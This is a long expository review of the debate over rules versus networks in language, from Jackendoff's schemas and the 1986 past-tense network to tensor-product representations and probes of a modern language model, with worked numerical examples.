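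The slogan also fails to distinguish the instances a speaker has stored from those a pattern allows. A pattern allows unlimited instances because its variable is open, so their number can't explain why the variable is open. The number of stored instances might explain it, since a learner could open a variable after meeting enough examples. But there is only weak evidence that this number alone is decisive. German speakers extend the plural -s far beyond the few nouns that have it. English speakers have stored thousands of compounds, and Jackendoff observes that they freely form new ones, so memorising many examples doesn't make a pattern unproductive either.

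A closer comparison is the English construction that repeats a noun around a preposition, as in "day by day" or "face to face". Speakers can use almost any suitable noun with "by", such as Jackendoff's "snake by snake". They know "toe to toe", "eye to eye", "cheek to cheek" and several others with "to", but Jackendoff finds "finger to finger" doubtful. A learner who has heard half a dozen examples with "to" has more than enough to form a general pattern, but still doesn't fully adopt it.

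The number of instances does help explain how schemas arise. In Jackendoff's favoured account of learning, a child first stores whole phrases such as "eat a cookie". The child's memory then compares stored items, and when several share a part, it creates a new item that keeps the shared part and replaces the rest with a variable. Repeating this process on the new items produces increasingly general schemas. "Hatred" yields no schema because it is the only example of its pattern, so there is nothing to compare it with.

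Enough words follow the patterns of "widen" and "sang" for each pattern to yield a schema, but the variable in each schema stays closed, so something else must open it. One proposal, Yang's Tolerance Principle, is based on the number of exceptions. Jackendoff and Audring say they are unsure exactly what leads a learner to treat a schema as productive. This is a serious gap, because in their theory only the open variable distinguishes the plural from the -en of "widen".

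### How much is a matter of degree

Much of the theory is graded, although the distinction between open and closed variables seems all-or-none. Every stored item has a resting activation, which is its readiness to respond when something in speech or thought matches it. Each use raises this activation, so common words respond faster than rare ones and tend to win when several candidates compete. Huettig and colleagues add that the increases shrink as an item approaches a ceiling, so another encounter with a very common word makes almost no difference. Disuse slowly lowers resting activation until the item is indistinguishable from the brain's background noise and the speaker has in effect forgotten it.

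Because schemas are stored items, all this applies to them too. Jackendoff and Audring cite evidence that a common sentence pattern responds more strongly than a rare one, just as a common word does. They also point to structural priming, people's tendency to reuse a sentence pattern they have recently met. They explain it as activation left over in the schema, the same mechanism that makes a recently heard word easier to recognise. This explanation is simple, but a network without schemas could behave similarly if each sentence slightly changed its weights.

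Activation also spreads along the links between items. Hearing "widen" partly activates "wide" and the -en schema, and both in turn strengthen "widen" as the best guess about what the listener heard. More activation should pass between words that are more clearly related. "Joy" should help a listener recognize "joyous" more than "malice" helps with "malicious", because the stress and a vowel change between "malice" and "malicious". Experiments have found this effect. A connectionist would predict much the same from overlapping patterns of activity.

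Jackendoff and Audring also suggest that productivity may come in degrees, with a continuous range between closed and open variables. Intermediate cases admit new words under special conditions, such as "Trumpification". Productivity is also uneven among English verbs made from nouns. People butter bread but don't "mustard" it, so the general pattern seems closed. Yet Jackendoff notes that names for means of attachment easily become verbs ("nail", "tape", "velcro"), as do names for means of communication ("phone", "email", "skype"). The theory leaves open whether these are small open schemas inside a larger closed one or whether the larger schema is more open in some regions than others.

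In a footnote to *Alternative Minimalist Visions of Language*, Jackendoff speculates that frequent use might make a schema productive by making it easier to activate, until it activates more readily than the particular items from which it arose. Productivity would then result from a gradual change in strength, although the schema would have contained a variable throughout.

Graded behaviour is therefore weak evidence against schemas. A rare schema may respond slowly or lose to a competitor and still contain a variable. McClelland and Bybee, replying to Jackendoff, argue that the units and structures of language are themselves a matter of degree.

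### Construction grammar and the objections

Jackendoff's theory is close to construction grammar, a family of theories that treat grammar as a store of learned patterns, called constructions. Goldberg (2013), in *Argument Structure Constructions versus Lexical*, sets out a similar scale, from words through fixed and partly filled idioms to patterns such as "the Xer the Yer" ("the more you read, the less you understand"), and then to patterns with no fixed words. Goldberg also attaches frequency information to constructions, whereas Jackendoff and Audring prefer to say that the brain keeps no record of frequency as such, and that frequent use shows up only as higher resting activation.

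Jackendoff and Audring differ from most construction grammarians mainly in accepting schemas that have no meaning, such as a verb-phrase schema that only specifies word order. Construction grammarians usually exclude these because they define a construction as a pairing of form with meaning or function. Jackendoff and Audring also make more use of direct links between items, such as "assassin" and "assassinate", where construction grammarians have usually looked for a more general pattern that covers both. Construction grammarians also tend to explain language entirely by general mental abilities, while Jackendoff and Audring leave room for some principles specific to language.

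Followers of Chomsky can reply that idioms and oddities such as "day by day" belong to the periphery of a language, and that a theory of its core may ignore them. Jackendoff anticipates this objection and answers that children have to learn the odd patterns too, and that a learning method that can handle them might well be able to learn the core. Linguists also can't tell in advance where the core ends. In "Bill drank the pub dry", the pub is not something that Bill drank, and the sentence can't also name what he did drink. Nobody says "Bill drank bourbon the pub dry". The idiomatic pattern, rather than the verb, determines which objects the verb can have, and this is something any theory of the core has to explain.

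Jackendoff also considers whether his account of learning is just analogy. He answers that analogy only connects existing items, while his procedure creates new ones that contain variables. He then says that connectionist models of analogical learning cannot encode variables, and that this is "fatal" to using them to explain how children learn language. He relies here on a narrower argument by Marcus, which applies to particular models and not to neural networks in general.

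In a largely favourable review, *Jackendoff, Ray & Jenny Audring. 2020. The Texture of the Lexicon*, Battefeld (2023) finds the book's treatment of productivity unconvincing. Jackendoff and Audring seem to regard productivity as a property of linguistic structures, when it might instead emerge from the way people use language. Battefeld adds that any recognisable pattern can serve as a basis for analogy, so perhaps no pattern is truly unproductive. The proposed range between closed and open variables partly answers this objection, and speakers' resistance to "colden" suggests that recognising a pattern is not enough to extend it. But without an account of what makes a variable open, calling it closed mostly restates that people don't extend the pattern.

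Battefeld also notes that much of the book's evidence comes from English, Dutch and German. In 2010, Jackendoff had already called his reliance on English a major shortcoming. He also argued, however, that speakers of languages such as Turkish, whose verbs can have over 10,000 forms, must assemble regular forms because they could not learn them all. This supports open variables for regular endings, but it is little evidence of whether closed schemas are as common in other languages as in English.

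Hamunen also questions whether learners form the schemas themselves or linguists merely see them afterwards. A linguist can write a schema for "widen" and "darken" after listing the words, but a speaker might have only the words and the links between them. Evidence that "widen" activates "darken" would not settle this, because activation could travel directly from one word to the other. New words such as "wugs" are better evidence of a schema because the speaker has no stored plural to retrieve, although the speaker could still form the word by analogy with "bugs". This evidence is not available for closed schemas, because they produce no new words.

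Huettig and colleagues nevertheless claim that the brain contains these structures, or neural equivalents of them, and that the notation is more than a way of describing languages. They picture the store as a network whose nodes have internal structure, as the entries for "cat" and the plural do. They reject networks whose nodes have only an activation level and connections, because they think such networks can't explain how the meanings of parts combine into the meaning of a whole. They acknowledge that nobody knows how neurons would implement their network or any of its rivals.

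## The view that regularity is a matter of degree in one network

Huettig and colleagues reject the kind of network that began the dispute. Rumelhart and McClelland presented that network in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986) to show that a mechanism can behave as if it followed a rule without containing any statement of the rule. They borrow the example of a honeycomb. A rule can describe its regular pattern, but the pattern arises because balls of wax press against one another.

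### How the 1986 network coded and learned verbs

The network turns the sound of a verb into the sound of its past tense. It represents the verb as a set of units that are each on or off. With one unit per sound, "pit" and "tip" would be identical, because the set doesn't record order. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore coded each sound together with its neighbours. "Came" then consists of three overlapping triples: "k" at the start of the word and before the vowel, the vowel between "k" and "m", and "m" after the vowel and at the end.

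With 35 different sounds, there are over 42,000 possible triples, and connecting them all would take about two billion weights. So the researchers broke each triple into combinations of phonetic properties, such as a vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth. They used 460 of these combinations, with one input unit for each, so no unit stands for a whole verb. The middle triple of "came" turns on sixteen of these units. The researchers also turned on most of the units that nearly matched, so that similar verbs would overlap more.

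Another 460 units represent the past tense. Every input unit connects to every output unit, which makes 211,600 weights, all zero before training, and there are no hidden units. Each output unit $i$ adds up the weights from the active input units to get a total, $net_i$, and comes on with probability

$$p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(net_i-\theta_i)/T}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the unit's threshold and $T$ sets how random the outcome is. A separate decoding network then finds the string of sounds that best accounts for the active output units.

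During training, the network receives a verb and its correct past tense. If an output unit is off when it should be on, the weight from every active input unit rises by 1 and the threshold falls by 1. If the unit is on when it should be off, training reverses both changes. If the unit is in the right state, its weights stay the same.

### A small example

A much smaller network might learn the past tenses of "keep", "seep", "walk" and "look". All four end in a "t" sound, but only "kept" changes its vowel. One output unit stands for the final "t" and another for the vowel change. To keep the arithmetic simple, the thresholds stay at 0 and $T$ is 1.

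Suppose training has corrected the vowel unit upwards six times for "keep", and downwards four times for "seep" and three times each for "walk" and "look". It has corrected the "t" unit upwards once for each verb. Adding up the corrections gives these weights:

| Input unit | Corrections to the vowel weight | Weight to vowel change | Weight to final "t" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in "p" or "k" | 6 − 4 − 3 − 3 | −4 | 4 |
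| Ends in "-eep" | 6 − 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Starts with "k" | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Starts with "s" | −4 | −4 | 1 |
| Starts with "w" | −3 | −3 | 1 |
| Starts with "l" | −3 | −3 | 1 |

For "keep", the vowel unit's total is −4 + 2 + 6 = 4, so the unit comes on 98% of the time. For the other three verbs, the total is −6 or −7, so the unit almost never comes on.

For the invented verb "feep", whose first sound is new to the network, the "t" unit's total is 4 + 2 = 6, and it comes on 99.8% of the time. The vowel unit's total is −4 + 2 = −2, and it comes on 12% of the time. The network will therefore usually produce "feeped" and occasionally "fept". For an invented verb that doesn't rhyme with "keep", such as "tark", the vowel unit's total is −4 and it comes on only 2% of the time.

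The difference between "feep" and "tark" comes from the "-eep" weight, which "keep" has raised and "seep" has lowered. A single upward correction for "creep, crept" would raise both of the weights that "feep" uses. The vowel unit's total for "feep" would then be 0, making "fept" as likely as "feeped". The network therefore uses the same weights for regular, irregular and new verbs, and what it learns about one verb affects the others.

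### Children's errors and new verbs

Rumelhart and McClelland chose 506 common verbs. They first trained the network with ten passes through the ten most frequent, eight of which are irregular. They then added 410 verbs, most of them regular, made 190 more passes through all 420, and tested the network on the remaining 86.

Children often say "came" correctly at first, later say "comed" or "camed" as well, and eventually settle on "came" again. The network went through a similar sequence. During the first ten passes, the correct forms of the common irregular verbs grew stronger relative to regularised forms such as "gived", then weakened sharply when the new verbs were added. The regularised forms were stronger until about the thirtieth pass, after which the correct forms gradually recovered.

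Rumelhart and McClelland showed why this happens using a network with eight input and eight output units. They first taught it one example of a regular pattern and one exception, and it learned them as two unrelated pairs. They then trained it on seventeen regular examples and the same exception. After ten passes it regularised the exception, and after forty it still did so more than half the time. It handled the exception reliably only by 500 passes. Until the network produced the regular examples almost perfectly, the corrections for them kept overriding those for the exception.

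The full network also reproduced finer details of children's errors. Like children, it often left verbs that end in "t" or "d" unchanged in the past tense, because many such verbs ("hit", "cut") do not change. Children tend to make errors like "goed" before errors like "wented", and the second kind also became relatively more common as the network learned.

In the speech of 31 young children, Bybee and Dan Slobin found that verbs like "blow, blew" were regularised most and verbs like "feel, felt" and "catch, caught" least. The network regularised verbs in a similar order, though verbs like "sing" and "break" matched the children's order less well. Bybee and Slobin suggested that children have trouble recognising "blew" as the past tense of "blow". This can't explain the network's errors, because training always supplied the two forms together. In the network, "felt" is easier because the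 regular verbs also strengthen a final "t" or "d".

On the 86 new verbs, the network set over 90% of the output units correctly. For "cling" it produced both "clinged" and "clung", and for "weep" both "weeped" and "wept". The correct form was among its strong responses for 60 of the 72 regular verbs, and it never produced the wrong pronunciation of -ed.

### What Pinker and Prince objected to

Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), drew the opposite conclusion from the same test. The network gave the correct form as its only strong response for just 48 of the 72 regular verbs. For six, including "jump" and "soak", it had no strong response at all. It also produced "membled" for "mailed" and "toureder" for "toured". Rumelhart and McClelland had pointed out that Berko's children gave the regular past tense of invented verbs only about half the time. Pinker and Prince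 reply that any adult can give the past tense of "soak", and that the network had seen 336 regular verbs about 200 times each.

The critics were right that the early networks extended patterns less readily than people do, and McClelland and Bybee concede this in *Gradience of Gradience* (2007). They say later networks closed the gap, and cite a 1991 past-tense network by Brian MacWhinney and Jared Leinbach.

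Pinker and Prince traced some of the failures to the coding. In the Australian language Oykangand, "albal" means "straight" and "albalbal" means "ramrod straight", but the two words consist of the same triples. "Slit" and "silt" have no triples in common, although they sound alike. With this coding, the network would also learn to reverse a verb's sounds as easily as to preserve them, but no known language forms words by reversal.

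Later networks did not use the triples. Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell's *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018) used a recurrent network, which reads a verb one sound at a time and updates its hidden units at each step. A second network then produces the past tense one sound at a time. This preserves the order of the sounds, so "albal" and "albalbal" are different inputs.

A deeper objection is that the past tense shares its pronunciation pattern with other endings. The choice between "t", "d" and an extra syllable also appears in participles and in adjectives such as "hooked", "horned" and "one-handed". A parallel choice between "s", "z" and an extra syllable appears in plurals, possessives and the shortened "is" of "Pat's here". Pinker and Prince explain all of this with two general rules of pronunciation. A network that handles only the past tense has to learn its share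 of the pattern separately, which makes the resemblance to plurals a coincidence. Kirov and Cotterell partly remedied this by training one network on the main English verb forms together.

The training schedule drew just as much criticism. When Rumelhart and McClelland added the 410 verbs, the proportion of regular verbs jumped from 20% to 80% and the errors began. They admitted that the schedule exaggerated the change in a child's experience, but argued that young children's vocabularies do grow suddenly. Seidenberg and Plaut list the schedule among the reasons critics rejected the model's account of children's errors. Kirov and Cotterell kept the vocabulary constant. Their network had no single period of regularisation, but individual irregular verbs switched back and forth between correct and regularised forms during training. Errors like "comed" therefore don't require a sudden increase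 in regular verbs, although the early dip in the 1986 results did depend on one.

Homophones cause a different problem. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same, but their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung". A network that receives only sounds can't tell them apart, however long it trains. Later networks, including Joanisse and Seidenberg's, added units for meaning. Pinker and Prince had doubted this solution because verbs with similar meanings, such as "slap", "strike" and "hit", form their past tenses in different ways. Meaning is therefore a poor general guide to the past tense, but a network needs only enough of it to distinguish the two homophones. Still, adding meaning means abandoning part of the original claim, that sound alone could determine the past tense.

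### Newer networks, from 2018 to 2022

Kirov and Cotterell's network produced the correct past tense for about 99% of regular verbs not seen in training, without outputs like "membled". On the invented verbs from Albright and Hayes's experiment, it also matched people's preferences somewhat better than Albright and Hayes's own rule-learning program did. Kirov and Cotterell concluded that modern networks had overcome most of the 1988 objections.

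Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater, in *Are We There Yet?* (2019), trained the same kind of network repeatedly from different random starting weights. The copies all learned the English verbs well, but their agreement with people on invented verbs varied considerably. When the researchers treated each copy as one speaker and pooled the results, these still matched people's responses less closely than the older rule-learning program's results did. Good performance on real verbs is therefore weak evidence that a network generalises the way people do.

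German plurals were a harder test, because no ending covers most nouns. Kate McCurdy, Goldwater and Adam Lopez, in *Inflecting When There's No Majority* (2020), asked German speakers for the plurals of invented nouns and gave the same nouns to recurrent networks. Both used -e most often, but speakers varied more and, unlike the networks, used -s and -en more often for nouns that sounded unusual. This supports part of Pinker's argument that people can extend a rare ending to unfamiliar words. However, two endings behaved this way, and a theory with a single default rule predicts only one.

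In *How Do We Get There?* (2022), Xiaomeng Ma and Lingyu Gao trained transformers on the English past tense. Accuracy on regular verbs depended strongly on how many different regular verbs were in the training data, but not on how often each verb occurred. The reverse was true for irregular verbs. Words-and-rules theory attributes this kind of difference to two systems, but here a single network produced it. However, the transformers' preferences for invented verbs correlated only weakly with people's.

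All these networks were small and learned only from lists of word forms. They settled the old question of whether a network can learn the regular past tense accurately, but they are much weaker evidence that people learn it in the same way.

### The argument from quasi-regularity

The overlap between irregular and regular verbs, which McClelland and Patterson used to argue against words-and-rules theory, may be a stronger reason for a single system. Seidenberg and Plaut give the example of "made", which would be the regular past tense of "to may" if English had such a verb. Such overlap is expected in a network with shared weights, because a form that fits the general pattern is easier to learn.

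Seidenberg and Plaut also find intermediate cases in compounds. People accept "rat-eater" but not "rats-eater", even for an animal that eats many rats. Rule theorists proposed that speakers form compounds from stored words before the regular plural rule applies. Irregular plurals are stored, so "mice-eater" should be as good as "mouse-eater". But when Todd Haskell, Maryellen MacDonald and Seidenberg asked people to rate such compounds, "mice-eater" scored between "rat-eater" and "rats-eater". Compounds with plurals like "wolves", which add the regular ending to an altered stem, scored between those with "mice" and those with "rats".

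Seidenberg and Plaut attribute the ratings to a preference for first words that are singular in both sound and meaning. "Rat" is singular in both, "mice" sounds singular because it lacks the -s but has a plural meaning, and "rats" is plural in both. This explains the intermediate cases without separating rules from memory. But it is incomplete, because "weapons inspector" and "awards ceremony" sound normal even though "weapons" and "awards" are plural in both sound and meaning.

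According to Seidenberg and Plaut, experiments on the past tense usually find that a factor that two-system theories predict will affect only irregular verbs also affects regular ones, but less. Defenders of these theories can attribute each such result to some outside influence. Seidenberg and Plaut allow that this may be correct, but warn that a theory with an extra explanation for every failed prediction becomes very hard to refute.

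The argument counts more against a strict division between rules and memory than against rules themselves. The linguists Morris Halle and K. P. Mohanan used rules to derive even irregular forms like "made", to capture what "made" shares with "make". Pinker and Prince sketched a learner that forms provisional rules, such as "add t after p", and merges those that make the same change. Each rule gains strength with every example and competes with the others, so graded strength and competition are not unique to networks. This learner would regularise irregular verbs for a while, as children do.

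### McClelland and Bybee's reply to Jackendoff

Jackendoff wrote that McClelland and Bybee believe in "no truly productive phenomena". They reply that they reject only a line between productive patterns and the rest. They define productivity as a pattern's tendency to apply to new forms, which can have any strength, including one that allows no exceptions. Jackendoff defines a productive pattern as one governed by a rule with a variable. Under his definition, a learner has to work out which patterns are productive, a problem that he and Audring leave partly unsolved. McClelland and Bybee's definition avoids this problem because each pattern becomes as productive as the learner's experience makes it.

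They also quote Jackendoff's 2002 remark that the existence of a rule in the brain is "more likely a matter of degree". They think he thereby concedes the argument, since neither the behaviour nor the mechanism is then all-or-none. They argue that giving each rule a strength still isn't enough, because people's willingness to add -ed depends on how the verb sounds, as Albright and Hayes had found. A rule that applies more or less strongly depending on what fills its variable is not the kind Marcus defends.

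This last point is a weaker objection to Jackendoff's view than to Marcus's. Jackendoff's memory can contain narrow schemas as well as broad ones, so a schema for verbs that sound like "rush" could reinforce the general one. The ending would then sound better on some verbs than on others, even though each schema still had a variable. Jackendoff and Audring's later suggestion that variables may be partly open is closer to McClelland's and Bybee's views, but it keeps the variable.

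McClelland and Bybee make the same claim about the structure inside words and phrases. They cite evidence that how often people use an expression partly determines how far it behaves as a combination of parts. One of their examples is "going to", which originally described movement towards a goal. Listeners often inferred an intention from it, and from the intention they could infer a prediction. As these inferences became part of its meaning, people used the phrase in more contexts, and frequent use shortened it to "gonna". A change like this has no obvious point at which "go", "-ing" and "to" became one unit. Jackendoff can treat "gonna" as a single stored item that keeps links to its former parts, but he would then need those links to weaken gradually.

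Jackendoff's main answer is that networks can't do what variables do. McClelland and Bybee report that he challenged connectionists to analyse the opening sentence of the pair's earlier article. The sentence ends with "what de Saussure called 'langue' and 'parole'", and McClelland and Bybee respond by changing this to "what Jones calls usage and performance". Readers then probably take both terms to describe how people talk, whereas "langue" and "parole" contrast the language system with its use. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the difference must come from knowledge of the subject. This shows that understanding the sentence takes more than grammar, but it doesn't show that grammar is unnecessary.

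Jackendoff also objected that a network can't represent the same word twice, as in "My cat can beat up your cat". McClelland and Bybee cite networks that solve this problem by giving each individual its own tag alongside the general properties of its kind, though the designers supplied the tags.

His most important objection was that a standard network can't learn a general relation such as "X is identical to Y". In reply, McClelland and Bybee trained a network on strings of ones and zeros, with an extra input digit that determined whether it should copy the string or change every 1 to 0 and every 0 to 1. The network needed about 1,000 examples at every string length they tried, from 1 to 30 digits. At 30 digits there are over two billion possible inputs, so the network could not have memorised the answers.

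This is good evidence that a network can generalise far beyond its examples, but it doesn't fully answer Marcus's version of the objection. McClelland and Bybee chose their strings at random, so every position contained many ones and many zeros. In Marcus's example, the last digit is always 0 during training, and the learner must then copy a 1 in that position. A network that learned to copy each position separately could succeed at the random strings and still fail at Marcus's example.

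### Whether anything stands for the pattern itself

Jackendoff's schemas have graded activation, so both sides can explain an occasional "fept". They still disagree about whether memory stores the pattern as an item separate from its instances.

Jackendoff treats the past-tense pattern as a separate item, a schema stored in memory beside forms such as "kept". A speaker could in principle lose the schema and still remember "kept". In the 1986 network, the pattern is only the combined effect of weights that were shaped by training on its instances and that the network still uses to produce them. McClelland does accept separate memories for particular events. He and his colleagues propose that one brain system stores these quickly while another slowly extracts what they have in common. But the slow system has no separate item for the pattern either.

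The small network above shows how damage could distinguish the two views. The closest thing it has to a rule is the weight of 4 from "ends in p or k" to the final "t", which all its verbs use. With that weight set to 0, "tark" gets its "t" only 50% of the time, "walk" 73% and "keep" 95%. The damage affects new verbs most, but it also affects known verbs, even the irregular one. Damage confined to a separate schema would also prevent "tarked", but it would leave the "t" of a stored "kept" intact.

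Networks could differ in how they store a regularity. Rumelhart and McClelland's network had no hidden units, so it could represent the past tense only in the weights between a verb's stem and its past-tense form. A network with hidden units could use some of them to represent the "-ed" ending. It would then have a separate representation of the pattern, even though it had learned the pattern gradually from examples.

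## The view that distributed patterns can carry out rules

Jackendoff thought that networks like the 1986 one couldn't explain language because they had no variables. Smolensky agrees that language needs variables, but he doesn't think a variable needs a unit of its own. In his proposal, a variable is a pattern of activity over many units, the word that fills it is another such pattern, and the network combines the two by multiplying them.

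### Jackendoff's four challenges

In *Foundations of Language*, Jackendoff lists four things that a neural model of language must be able to do. One is to keep track of who does what to whom, however complicated the sentence. In "The cat that the dog bites chases the mouse", a listener has to connect "cat" to "bites" as the victim and to "chases" as the pursuer. Neuroscientists call this kind of temporary connection binding, and even a short sentence requires many bindings. In *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*, Gayler counts about 130 items and 160 relations in Jackendoff's diagram of "The little star's beside a big star". In *Neural blackboard architectures of combinatorial structures in cognition*, van der Velde and de Kamps put the number of possible sentences of up to twenty words at 10<sup>20</sup> or more, which is too many for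 the brain to reserve a neuron for each.

The sentence about the stars also illustrates what Jackendoff calls the Problem of 2. If the word "star" always activates the same neurons, hearing it a second time only activates them again, and nothing records that one star is little and the other big.

The third challenge is variables. From "John gives Mary a book", a listener can infer that Mary now owns the book. The same inference works for "Dumbledore gives Harry a broom", so the listener must know something about givers, receivers and gifts in general.

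Jackendoff's last challenge concerns memory. Someone who hears "Dumbledore is headmaster of Hogwarts" first keeps it in mind, probably through continuing activity in certain neurons. To remember it next year, the brain has to change the connections between neurons. Jackendoff asks how things as different as activity and connections can hold the same structure, and how the brain can store it after a single hearing.

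Networks of the time struggled with new combinations of familiar words. Van der Velde and colleagues trained recurrent networks to predict the next word in sentences such as "boy sees girl" and "dog hears cat". The networks learned these sentences perfectly but treated "boy hears girl" much like a random string of words.

### Multiplying words by roles

Smolensky had published an answer to much of this in 1990, twelve years before Jackendoff's book. It divides a structure into roles and fillers. In "dog bites man", "dog" fills the subject role and "man" fills the object role. Each role and each filler has its own vector, a list of numbers that a network can hold as the activations of its units. Two numbers each are enough for an example:

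| Fillers | Roles |
|---|---|
| dog = (1, 2) | subject = (1, 1) |
| man = (3, 1) | object = (1, −1) |

The example leaves out the verb because it is the same in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Adding the vectors for "dog" and "man" gives (4, 3) for both sentences, so the sum doesn't show who bites whom.

Smolensky therefore multiplies each filler by its role before adding. The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role and arranges the results in a grid. For "dog bites man", the sum of dog ⊗ subject and man ⊗ object is

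$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and for "man bites dog", the sum of man ⊗ subject and dog ⊗ object is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

To find the subject of the first sentence, the network multiplies each row of its grid by the subject vector, adds the products and halves the total. The top row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the bottom row gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the answer is (1, 2), or "dog". Using the object vector instead gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, or "man". Halving corrects for the length of the role vectors. The method recovers each word exactly because the role vectors are at right angles, so the word in one role doesn't affect the result for the other.

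Every number in these grids depends on both words, and no unit stands for "dog" or for "subject". But the procedure for finding the subject works for any word, including one the network has never encountered, so the subject role behaves as a variable. The encoding also allows operations that don't depend on which words are used. Reversing the signs in the right-hand column of the first grid swaps the subject and object, producing the second grid, and the same change works for any other sentence in this format. A network could make this change with fixed connections, two of which have a weight of −1. The swap is a single operation over variables, so it is a rule, even though the network contains no statement of it.

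The grid for "dog bites dog" has 2 and 0 in its top row and 4 and 0 in its bottom row. It returns "dog" for both roles, so a word can occur twice if it has a different role each time.

### Keeping the vectors short

The main practical drawback is that the representations grow with each binding. Binding a 1,000-number vector for a word to a 1,000-number vector for its role produces a million numbers. If the result is itself part of a larger structure, as "the cat that the dog bites" is, binding it to another role produces a billion. Gayler's vector symbolic architectures avoid this growth by compressing each product to the length of the original vectors.

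In the version Gayler uses for examples, binding multiplies only the numbers in matching positions. With the vectors above, "dog" as subject is (1, 2), "man" as object is (3, −1), and their sum is (4, 1). Multiplying this by the subject vector gives (4, 1) again, which is closer to "man" than to "dog". Two numbers are too few for this method because the other word interferes. If the vectors are random and have thousands of numbers, the interference doesn't resemble any particular word. The network can then find the right word by comparing the result with all the stored word vectors.

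Gayler also shows that the Problem of 2 is harder than "dog bites dog" suggests. Binding "little" to "star" and "big" to "star" and adding the results keeps the two stars apart. But the same method gives "a little star and a red star" exactly the same vector as "a little red star", because

$$\text{little}\times\text{star}+\text{red}\times\text{star}=(\text{little}+\text{red})\times\text{star}$$

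Gayler's solution is to give each object a tag and bind all its properties to that tag. Each tag comes from shuffling the numbers in the object's description, so the network's designers don't have to supply the tags.

If every number in the vectors is 1 or −1, multiplying a vector by itself gives all ones, which makes substitution simple. Multiplying a stored structure that contains "bug" by the product of "bug" and "wug" cancels "bug" and leaves "wug" in its place. Any part of a remembered example can therefore serve as a variable. Gayler suggests that a system might store only particular episodes, with rules arising as regularities in the substitutions those episodes allow. Such a system would form "wugs" by analogy with "bugs" while still using a variable, so the two explanations of Berko's result are less opposed than they look.

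These architectures use the same kind of vector for a sentence held in working memory and a fact stored in long-term memory, and they can add a new item in one step. But they depend on good design rather than training, and Gayler concedes that nobody had yet built one that could construct the right structure for whatever sentence it received.

Van der Velde and de Kamps answer the same challenges without role vectors. In their model, each word has one group of neurons, which can link temporarily to a "blackboard" of reusable groups for noun phrases and verb phrases. "Cat chases mouse" links "cat" to one noun-phrase group and "mouse" to another. Separate connections then link these groups to the verb's group, one for the chaser and one for the chased. In a later sentence, "cat" links to a different noun-phrase group, which keeps the two mentions apart while knowledge about cats stays in one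 place. In a simulation, the model answered "Whom does the cat chase?" while also holding "mouse chases cat" and "cat bites dog". A drawback is that the model needs a lot of wiring, because every noun must have a ready-made connection to every noun-phrase group. It also needs control circuits that can already distinguish subjects from objects.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Even a complete success along these lines might not help connectionism. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) argues that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that the dog bites the man can also think that the man bites the dog. A symbol system explains this because both thoughts arrange the same symbols in the same kind of structure. A network without such structure might learn one thought and not the other, so it can't explain why people can always think both.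 If a network does have such structure, the paper argues, the symbols explain the systematicity and the network only shows how a brain might implement them, so psychologists could ignore the network much as a programmer can ignore transistors.

Smolensky rejects both options and holds that symbolic descriptions of a network are approximations that become exact only in an ideal limit. The example above shows what this could mean. Suppose training leaves the object role at (1, −0.8) instead of (1, −1), and the network still looks for the subject in the same way. For "dog bites man", it now recovers (1.3, 2.1), which is "dog" plus a tenth of "man". Describing the subject as "dog" would predict most of what the network does, but it would miss occasional errors that depend on which word is the object, whereas in a true symbol system the object could not affect the subject.

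A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that a computer with a faulty memory chip is still a symbol system. Smolensky's position is therefore more interesting if the departures from symbolic behaviour are useful. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, conjecture that these departures might help a network combine systematic and statistical knowledge.

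Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, point out that language models now do many of the things that once seemed to require symbols. About 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, a 2019 model, have a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data has. Models also combine ideas that are unlikely to have occurred together in training, for example by writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that such abilities no longer show that human thought uses symbols.

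They still see a role for symbols in describing the problem a mind or network has to solve, rather than the process that solves it. Symbolic systems largely generate the text and computer code that language models learn from, so a model can learn to approximate a grammar without containing one. On this view, settling whether the process is symbolic requires evidence from inside the network.

### Tensor products inside trained networks

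McCoy and colleagues looked for that evidence using a method called DISCOVER. They choose a set of fillers and roles, then define a formula that adds up their tensor products and converts the total into a vector of the right length. They fit the formula so that its vectors match a trained network's as closely as possible. Then they replace the network's vectors with the formula's and check whether the network still gives the right output.

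They first tried this on small networks that reversed lists of letters, turning "Q M Z" into "Z M Q". The best roles gave each letter's position counted from both ends of the list. With these, the substitution left the output correct at least 99.98% of the time in each of ten networks. Across three tasks and four types of network, the lowest average was 97.3%. Coding each letter by its neighbours, as Rumelhart and McClelland had coded sounds, did worse, although it allowed 729 roles instead of 21. A formula that ignored order failed on all three tasks, but it worked well for networks that had learned to alphabetize the letters, a task in which their original order doesn't matter. The networks therefore seem to have developed this structure when the task required it.

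The researchers then examined the vector that each of seven language models produces for the full stop at the end of a sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from this vector. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", this network reconstructed the sentence perfectly even when the vector came from a tensor-product formula. This shows that another network can decode the structure, but not that the language model uses it.

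To test whether a model can use substitute vectors in place of its own, the researchers gave six tasks to GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights. The tasks included arithmetic, logic, Python code and turning active sentences into passive ones. The researchers replaced the model's vectors for nearly every token of each problem, at all 25 layers, and let the model finish the task. When the substitutes used roles suited to the task, such as "adjective describing the object", average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own on every task.

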